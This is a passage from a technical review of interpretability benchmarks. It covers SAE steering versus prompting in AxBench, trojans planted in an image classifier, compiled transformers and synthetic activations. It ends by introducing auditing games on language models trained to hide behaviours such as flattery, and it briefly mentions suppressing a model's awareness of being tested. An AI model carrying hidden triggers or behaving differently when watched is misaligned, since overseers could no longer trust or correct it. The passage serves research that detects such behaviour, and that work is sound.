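Other critics doubt that practical tasks settle much. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for pragmatic research will leave it unclear what works until someone formally defines a "concrete task". *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and task scores, because the scores will crowd out understanding.

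The evidence for the pragmatic position is also less independent than it looks, because Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an author of all four main works: the study of 113 datasets, the harmful-intent experiments, SAEBench and the December argument. The experimental results still stand, but the works agree on the lesson partly because they come from one research programme.

### Choosing an SAE or choosing another method

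For people who have already decided to use an SAE, SAEBench largely solves the problem that prompted it. It would expose a design that improves reconstruction by absorbing features, and it showed the value of a design that the old ranking underrated. It is much less useful for choosing between an SAE and another method, because nearly all its comparisons are between SAEs.

Some of the missing comparisons would take little extra work. The sparse probing test already stores the model's activations, so a full linear probe on them needs only a short training run, and Karvonen and colleagues report that such a probe reaches 94% accuracy on the trained Pythia model. RAVEL already has a reference score of 0.87. For spurious correlation removal, the obvious rival method is to delete the gendered words and retrain the classifier. Only unlearning would need more effort, since researchers would first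 have to agree on which rival method to run and how long to tune it.

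## AxBench and the comparison with prompting

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic amplified one SAE latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. This became the best-known example of steering, but it did not show whether editing activations worked any better than asking the model to keep mentioning the bridge.

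Earlier benchmarks did not answer this either. According to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), they covered only a few methods, used a limited set of tasks or made the model continue a fixed opening. AxBench tests steering on hundreds of concepts and compares it with prompting and fine-tuning.

### How the benchmark works

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for SAE latents. Wu and colleagues took 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept therefore has a latent that is supposed to represent it. Typical labels are "References to academic papers and their formatting" and "Biographical information about a person".

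For each concept, GPT-4o-mini then writes 72 positive examples by answering instructions with text that includes the concept. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's own answers to unrelated instructions. The test set adds hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be an answer about a savings bank. The training data for one concept cost less than a cent.

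In the concept detection task, each method scores how strongly a concept is present in new text, and the benchmark reports the AUROC. In the steering task, the model answers 10 ordinary user requests while the researchers add a direction $w$ to the activations at every token:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha w$$

The methods differ in how they choose $w$. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. A probe uses the weights of a linear classifier, and an SAE uses the latent's decoder direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the positive answers more likely.

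Steering has no effect if the strength $\alpha$ is too low and ruins the answer if it is too high. The researchers therefore try 14 strengths for each concept, choose the one that does best on five of the requests, and report its score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept even where it seems out of place, and the researchers put this prompt before the request.

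### Why one zero cancels the rest

GPT-4o-mini also judges the answers. It gives each one 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the request ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three is 0, the score is 0. The table compares this with an ordinary average.

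| Answer | $C$ | $I$ | $F$ | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that ignores the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Fluent text about the concept that ignores the request | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Mediocre in every respect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer that mentions the concept awkwardly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

With an ordinary average, a method that did nothing would score 1.33 and beat one that brought in the concept but was mediocre in every respect. The harmonic mean prevents this because $1/C$ grows without limit as $C$ approaches 0, which pushes the mean to 0.

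An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so the SAEs' average of 0.165 in the steering task means that at least 83% of their answers had a zero somewhere.

### Results on the two Gemma models

Each cell gives the result for Gemma-2-2B, then for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the two layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | not applicable | 0.68 / not run |
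| LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights | not applicable | 0.64 / 0.59 |
| LoReFT, which trains an edit to the activations | not applicable | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.16 / 0.17 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training data | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
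| Word counts | 0.92 / 0.91 | not applicable |

Prompting beat SAE steering on about 94% of concepts, and its lead was wider on the larger of the two models. Most other methods scored about the same or lower on the larger model. Fine-tuning all weights took too much compute to run widely, so its score covers only 20 concepts.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but the worst of these methods at steering. A direction that separates texts with and without a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. The two SAE rows follow the same pattern. Choosing the latent by how well it classified the training examples raised the average detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering slightly worse.

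The detection scores are weak evidence of what Gemma represents because, as with deception probes, nearly all of the task can be done by reading the text. A classifier that only counted words, without access to the model, did about as well as the better SAE. The prompting baseline for detection, in which GPT-4o-mini reads the text, came within 0.013 of the best method on average.

Two choices may have lowered the SAEs' scores. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version to steer the version trained to follow instructions. They also added the latent's direction to the activations, whereas Anthropic had held the latent at a fixed value. When they tried Anthropic's procedure, it scored lower on average (0.09 against 0.17).

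### Choosing latents by their effect

A more serious objection is that the test depended on the labels. All the trained methods learn from examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit a label, so they are trained on the same concept the judge scores. The SAE's latent existed before anyone labelled it, so if the label is wrong, the benchmark scores the latent on a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor scores partly reflect the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract patterns.

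Even a correct label may describe only what activates a latent and not what the latent does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when projected onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in the list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much the listed tokens gain:

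$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Latents rarely scored high on both. Input scores were high in the early layers, and output scores were high in the last third of the model.

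Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents with a high enough output score.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
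| LoRA, as reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims that selecting latents improves scores two- to threefold, but this is true only relative to the originally reported scores. Compared with the rerun, selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Most of the layer 31 gain over the original score was already present in the rerun, before any selection.

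Filtering out a latent also removes its concept, so the filtered rows average over fewer concepts than the rows for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting, which cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for any method. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how much this can matter. When the minimum for fluency and relevance was raised slightly, one method's gain over the unsteered model seemed to rise from 96% to 119%, only because concepts it handled badly had dropped out. Arad and colleagues could have avoided the problem by scoring the other methods on only the surviving concepts.

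Later papers support the general point that a latent's activations are a poor guide to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that steering with the latents most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal. After removing latents that barely changed the output, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the share of remaining latents that did not respond even at the highest strength tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B to 46% at layer 36.

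### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe their work as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with the tags that users attach to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold, and scored the match with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, if a latent picks out 100 posts, 80 of them tagged "baseball", and the forum has 160 posts with that tag, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. They adjusted the score to make common and rare tags comparable and to penalize false alarms heavily.

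They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag per forum. The experiments used layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs that had about 131,000 latents, of which only around ten were active at a time. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 requests and used cross-validation to choose one.

In Jørgensen and Hansen's charts, tags from several forums brought SAE steering level with AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6, but prompting still did better. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept part of the score alone. The latents therefore did push the model towards the topics that the tags named, and most of the remaining gap came from damage to the rest of the answer. A model steered with an "alcohol" latent scored 1.5 when asked how to say "good evening" in French, because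 it answered correctly but then advised the user to drink responsibly. A model steered with a "China" latent scored 0 when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, because it described Beijing.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a fair test of whether the method generalises. The procedure picks the latents as well as the labels, so the gain could come from either or both. When they restored the original Neuronpedia labels, the latents they had picked still steered better than random ones, so some of the gain comes from the choice of latents. Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference.

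The comparison with LoRA is loose. The LoRA score comes from other layers and from AxBench's 500 concepts, many awkwardly worded, whereas the new scores come from simple one-word topics and the best 50 matches among 131,000 latents. Prompting scores also rose on these topics. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all latents, but *AxBench* describes choosing it separately for each concept. The new method steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly.

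Most importantly, the procedure uses thousands of human-labelled posts. SAEs appeal to researchers because they need no labels, and AxBench had already tried one way of adding labels, which did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen show that an SAE contains some directions that steer about as well as LoRA, but they used labelled data to find them. With such data, a researcher could also train a steering direction directly.

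### Whether readable latents steer better

If a latent's label is a poor guide to its effect, a high automated interpretability score may not help anyone who wants to steer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench, using 100 labelled latents from each SAE.

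To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, it checks whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation between how readable an SAE's latents were and how well it steered was $\tau = 0.298$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with more readable latents was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents ($\tau = 0.54$). Among those with 520, it was slightly negative but not significant.

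Wang and colleagues also proposed choosing latents by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token rises or falls. Steering scores rose on all three models.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

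The abstract reports an improvement of 52.52% over the output score. This figure is the difference between two average gains over unselected latents, about 128% and 75%. Relative to the output score, the improvement is about 30%. The procedure also tries several groups of latents for each SAE and keeps the group that steers best, which inflates the result if the same answers are used to choose the group and to score it.

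With the chosen latents, $\tau$ fell to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that readability is at best irrelevant among the latents that steer well. Their evidence for no relation is weaker than their evidence for the modest relation they found at first, because picking the best group for each SAE adds noise that would hide a weak relation. One SAE design, TopK, still showed a clear relation ($\tau = 0.47$). The study compares SAEs by their averages, so it doesn't show whether the more readable latents within a single SAE steer better.

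The practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. A researcher who chose between two SAEs by interpretability score would pick the worse one for steering about a third of the time, and testing the latents directly takes little compute. Arad's output score needs only one model run per latent.

### What the judge adds to the error

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the training examples and steering prompts, and judges whether the concept is present. If its outputs reflect an unusual interpretation of a label, the prompts and the trained directions will share that interpretation, but an SAE latent will not. This could put SAEs at a disadvantage, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

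The detection task gives a rough idea of the judge's accuracy, because prompting there means asking GPT-4o-mini the same question about the concept that it answers as judge. Its AUROC was 0.93 on text it had mostly written itself. The judge is clearly fallible, although some of the errors may be in the labels rather than its ratings.

Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, wrongly giving 0 for one aspect lowers it much more than wrongly giving 1. If an answer deserves 2 for everything, the score falls to 1.5 when the judge gives 1 for the concept, and to 0 when the judge misses the concept altogether. Jørgensen and Hansen found several cases of the second kind. A model steered towards birds described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave 0 for ornithology. Another, steered with a "training" latent, drew a house out of the word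 "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and also got 0. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects more generously than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, but there was no clear sign that it favoured particular methods.

The *AxBench* paper includes an example with odd ratings. A model steered towards enjoyable experiences was asked to explain natural selection and wrote about picnics and laughter, but the paper lists ratings of 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance to the request. The preceding example has the same ratings, so this may be a copying error.

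Random mistakes by the judge mostly cancel out over 500 concepts, so they can't explain why Arad and colleagues got 0.387 for SAEs at layer 31 when the original figure was 0.140. A difference in how the two teams applied the steering is a more likely cause, although a systematic change in the judge could also contribute. The prompting score has been much easier to reproduce. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, against the original 1.075.

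### Whether prompting is the right rival

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They call steering with latents a form of controlled damage. This is no objection to a claim about usefulness, since someone who wants a model to mention baseball doesn't care why the prompt works better.

A claim about how the model works doesn't depend on whether steering beats a prompt. A researcher who amplifies a latent labelled "baseball" and sees the model write about baseball has learned that the direction influences that topic, even if a prompt does it better. The claim needs a comparison with directions that should not have the effect, such as other latents of similar strength or a direction computed from shuffled examples, which AxBench doesn't include. The concept rating is the part of AxBench's score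 that applies to this claim, since the relevance and fluency ratings mostly measure side effects.

Prompting has limits as an alternative even for practical purposes. It requires a concept that someone can name, and AxBench takes its concepts from a list of labels, so it doesn't measure whether an SAE can find something nobody thought to ask about. Developers also can't rely on a prompt to find out whether a model does something other than what it is told, as when Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A benchmark of such tasks might rank the methods differently.

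### Which papers make the comparison

Several steering papers now evaluate on AxBench and include prompting in the comparison. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) marks each result where steering beats a prompt and breaks the AxBench scores into their three parts. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses prompting as its AxBench baseline and reports a higher overall score. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies the three ratings and the harmonic mean to a different set of targets, and highlights its gains over other steering methods. Adopting the scoring formula alone does not fix the original problem, which was the missing comparison with a prompt.

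As of October 2026, the broadest comparison is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 23 methods on AxBench's set of 500 concepts, with a control that uses randomly divided examples. AxBench checks side effects only through relevance and fluency, so the paper also measures knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and truthfulness. Some methods had a higher concept score than prompting, but none did so without more side effects overall. One recent method, in the variant that edits every layer, raised the concept score by 1.30 points on Gemma-2-9B but reduced the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. The comparison did not include *MetaSteer*, so its claim to beat prompting has not yet been tested on the wider set of measures.

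AxBench directly addresses the failure that prompted it, since a demonstration like the Golden Gate Bridge would now have to be compared with a one-line request scored by the same judge. Its tuning procedure favors steering more than real use would, because it picks a new steering strength for each concept with the judge's help. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) instead fixes the configuration and tests whether a method stays reliable when conditions change.

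## Test cases whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the correct account of how GPT-2 works, so researchers cannot check a method's account against it. They have instead compared methods with each other, with intuition, or with circuits worked out by hand. Those circuits are unreliable too, since the indirect-object circuit failed several of the tests that Shi and colleagues ran on it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare the situation to inventing a microscope lens without having a familiar shape to test it on.

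Researchers can check an interpretability method against a known answer by building that answer into the test case. In an image classifier with a planted cue, they know one thing the network relies on and little else. In a transformer trained to follow a known circuit, they know which component does which step, but not how its weights do it. In a transformer compiled from a program, they know the purpose of every weight. Synthetic activations give researchers the most complete knowledge, because they know every feature in every data point, but the data come from a formula rather than a network.

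### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned to use the background, they tested it on pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo. It sorted these with 97% accuracy, so a correct saliency map has to highlight the background.

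The researchers used the structural similarity index to compare maps from 15 saliency methods with two ideal maps. One ideal map puts all the weight on the background. The other adjusts this for the scores the method gives the same background with no animal in front of it. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the adjusted version, while random noise scored almost 0. The researchers conclude that the methods can identify the cue.

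The scoring was generous because each method's own output helps determine the adjusted map it is scored against. Two variants of SmoothGrad had the two highest scores on the adjusted map but scored only 0.06 and 0.08 on the unadjusted one. Guided backpropagation did about as well as the plain gradient (0.82 against 0.83), although the same paper confirms that its output does not depend on the upper layers' weights. The method probably traces the bamboo stalks because they have edges.

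The methods failed to reveal a different planted fault, mislabelled training data. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled picture with the maps from a network that had learned the picture's correct label. The maps were similar for every method (similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99), so they are of little use for detecting wrong labels.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal model to 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Testers rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

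### Trojans in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted rule that ties a trigger in the input to a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They altered about 1 in 3,000 training images for each patch or style trojan, and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 for each natural trojan. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

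| Type | Example of a trigger | Network's answer | How often the four trojans of this type work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley pasted anywhere in the picture | Bullfrog | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The picture redrawn in the texture of elephant skin | Ice cream | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the photo | Cicada | 31% to 43% |

The last row shows that a network may follow a planted rule only part of the time. A tool that misses the fork rule has missed something the network does in fewer than half of the relevant photos.

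The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, and measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little better than an edge detector, if at all. This result is worse than the one in the bird and dog experiment, partly because an edge detector is a much stronger baseline than random noise.

Someone hunting for an unknown trigger has no images that contain it, so feature synthesis tools build an image from scratch. They push the network towards a chosen answer, such as "cicada", in the hope that the image will look like the trigger, in this case a fork. Casper and colleagues tested nine of these tools, two of them new. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool led people to the right trigger more than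 half the time, and none worked reliably for style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine tools gave the best result, though not by a significant margin.

These scores probably overstate how well the tools work. Networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, and the researchers point out that this may make trojans easier to find than ordinary faults. Someone investigating a real fault also doesn't get a list of eight possible answers.

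### Compiling a program into weights

A planted cue can confirm one association, but a claim about a whole mechanism needs a model whose mechanism someone has written down. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. This one computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x":

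```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks at the selected positions. For the input "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then turns each operation into a block of the network. An operation on single characters, such as the one in the program's first line, becomes an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. The averaging becomes an attention layer, which moves information between positions. Tracr then puts the blocks in order, assigns each variable its own direction in the activations, and writes out the weights. The resulting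 model has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. Two of the model's four layers do nothing, because the design always alternates attention and MLP layers.

### Marking a recovered circuit

The compiled model has six parts in sequence: the input, attention layer 1, MLP layer 1, attention layer 2, MLP layer 2 and the output. Each part can send information to any later one, which makes 15 possible connections. The program uses four of them. Suppose a circuit-finding method returns five connections:

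| Connection | In the true circuit? | Returned by the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP 1 (which character it is) | Yes | Yes |
| MLP 1 to attention 2 (`is_x`) | Yes | Yes |
| Input to attention 2 (the character's position) | Yes | No |
| Attention 2 to output (the answer) | Yes | Yes |
| Input to output | No | Yes |
| MLP 1 to output | No | Yes |
| The other nine | No | No |

Precision is the share of returned connections that are correct, and recall is the share of correct connections that the method returned:

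$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

Miller and colleagues showed that the missing connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. If the answer key follows resample ablation, recall rises to 3/3 while precision stays at 0.6. So even with a complete record of how a model was built, the answer key depends on which ablation researchers choose.

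Most methods only rank connections, so precision and recall depend on the cutoff. Papers often report the AUROC instead, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose 4 of 15 connections are true, and a method ranks them 1st, 2nd, 4th and 9th. They outrank the 11 false ones in 38 of 44 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.86. But recovering the whole circuit means accepting the top nine connections, five of which are wrong. The problem grows with model size, because thousands of irrelevant connections at the bottom of the ranking can bring the AUROC close to 1 even if most of the connections at the top are wrong.

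### Training a network to follow a circuit

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and keep each variable in its own place in the activations, where it can be read directly. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer numbers. A model that counts "x"s still worked with 6 numbers per position instead of 14.

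A compiled model that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched those of the original (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original had one slot for each possible target position, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. The compressed model was more realistic, but the program it was compiled from no longer described its mechanism exactly.

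Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start with an ordinary transformer and train it to behave like the compiled one, including when someone tampers with its insides. They assign each component of the compiled model $H$ to a component of the new network $M$. During training, they run both models on an input $b$ while swapping in activations from another input $s$, and minimise

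$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; M_{V' \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \;+\; w \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; M_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

together with the usual penalty for wrong answers. Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, $V$ is a component of the compiled model, $V'$ is its counterpart, $U$ is a component with no assigned role, $y_b$ is the correct answer and $w$ is a weight.

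For the program that counts "x"s, replacing the `is_x` values in a run on "xaax" with those from a run on "aaaa" makes the compiled model answer 0 everywhere, and the first term trains the new network to do the same. The second term trains it to give the correct answer even when a component with no role has its activations swapped. Earlier work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues used only the first term, and Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the intended circuit then did some of the computation.

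The collection contains 86 small transformers. One follows a simplified indirect-object circuit, and the rest follow compiled programs. The transformers' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and circuits seem harder to find in them than in the compiled models.

When the researchers checked the planted circuits with mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output. Under zero ablation, some components outside it did too. The researchers suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The training method also allows components outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, which zero ablation would remove and mean ablation would preserve.

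The researchers then used the AUROC over connections to compare five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, patches connections one at a time and drops those that make little difference. It significantly outperformed the other methods, except for a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. Subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off, had looked about as good as ACDC when Conmy and colleagues compared the two on a few tasks, mostly with hand-found circuits. On these networks, ACDC did better (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC result scored higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time.

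### Synthetic activations

SAEs need data with thousands of features, and a network that runs one small program has only a few. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations directly, without a network. Each data point is a sum of about 34 directions at varying strengths, taken from a set of 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. The smaller test by Korznikov and colleagues works in much the same way.

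The benchmark also includes structure that real concepts seem to have. A few features are common and most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent "animal" is, and never together with a sibling such as "bird". The benchmark's standard SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

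Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score an SAE by matching each latent with the planted feature whose direction is closest. They treat the latent as a detector for that feature, compute its F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and average the scores over all latents.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite reconstructing the data poorly. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern on Gemma, and the researchers who built the synthetic data take the match as a sign that their results carry over to real models. Some of the agreement probably comes from the design of the data, because the planted trees suit the nested dictionaries that Matryoshka SAEs learn.

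Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions worsened the other designs' reconstruction, but it improved matching pursuit's reconstruction and made its feature recovery less accurate. Matching pursuit was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Nobody could have established this on a language model, where the true features are unknown and researchers cannot control how tightly they are packed.

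Linear probes reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available for a better method to find. The probes used labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, which SAEs don't get, so the gap between probes and SAEs overstates what a better SAE design could gain.

### The objection that planted cases are too artificial

Critics can object that none of these test cases resemble a large language model, and the people who built them largely agree. A compiled model has tidy variables, an InterpBench network runs a single algorithm, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to simulate.

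Researchers who use these tests defend them on the grounds that failure counts against a method, even though success doesn't show that it will work on other models. Lindner and colleagues call an evaluation on compiled models a minimum bar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs assume models represent concepts as directions, so a design that fails on data where this is true by construction is unlikely to work elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for circuits. Garriga-Alonso is an author of the last two papers, so their agreement is not independent.

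The reply holds only if the test case satisfies the assumptions of the method being tested. Synthetic activations do this for SAEs, but the reply is weaker for InterpBench, where plain edge attribution patching and subnetwork probing did badly. Both methods depend on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until the swaps gave the expected result every time. If so, the way they planted the circuits handicapped these methods, and the failure is weak evidence of how they would do on an ordinary model. Lindner and colleagues had already noted that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have.

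Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also draw a stronger conclusion than their data allow. They argue that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption that concepts are directions, because SAEs fail even when that assumption holds. Their results do show a problem with the SAEs, but the assumption could still be wrong for real models, and then even a perfect SAE design would not be enough.

### Who uses the test beds

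Conmy and colleagues used Tracr to evaluate circuit finding in 2023. In 2024, Miller and colleagues used compiled models to evaluate faithfulness scores, and Shi and colleagues used them to evaluate circuit tests. InterpBench includes 59 programs from TracrBench, a later collection of Tracr programs. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes an InterpBench model.

According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, nearly every paper on SAE designs includes an experiment on synthetic data with planted features. Their examples from 2025 include the papers that introduced Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. But each team builds its own data, in some cases with fewer than ten features, so readers can't compare results across papers. SynthSAEBench is an attempt to give teams a shared set of synthetic data.

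Chanin has since used the synthetic data to test the SAE benchmarks themselves. In his 2026 audit, he trained 35 SAEs of five designs on it and added three deliberately damaged SAEs and an oracle, an artificial SAE that returns the planted features exactly. The oracle should rank above the damaged SAEs, so a measure that places it below any of them can't be measuring feature recovery.

For image models, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) checks its own tests of explanation methods by reusing the planted-background design to see whether the method that does best on those tests is also the most promising for exposing the planted cue.

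### What a pass leaves open

Recovering a planted mechanism shows that a method can find mechanisms of that kind. Researchers can only plant mechanisms they can write down, and training may produce others. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets, but on Gemma they scored about as well as versions with frozen random parts.

Knowing what to look for also helps more than it seems to. In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers already knew that the background was the cue and checked whether the maps showed it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often expose a cue that someone already suspects, but seem less effective when nobody expects it. A fairer test keeps the answer from the person using the tool. The trojan survey partly did this, and researchers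 have since done it with language models trained to have a hidden behaviour.

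## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

When researchers train a language model to flatter its users, they know that it flatters people but not which weights or activations produce the flattery. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans. Researchers can check every connection that a method identifies in a compiled transformer, but in a model organism they can only check whether an auditor using the method discovers the flattery. If the auditor names a latent or a circuit as the cause, the training records don't show whether this is right.

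The test uses ordinary large language models trained to have a hidden behaviour. The task is realistic because the auditor has to work out what is wrong with a model without a list of options. Researchers call this an auditing game. They run it with and without a tool, and the difference in success measures what the tool adds to talking to the model.

### The first auditing game

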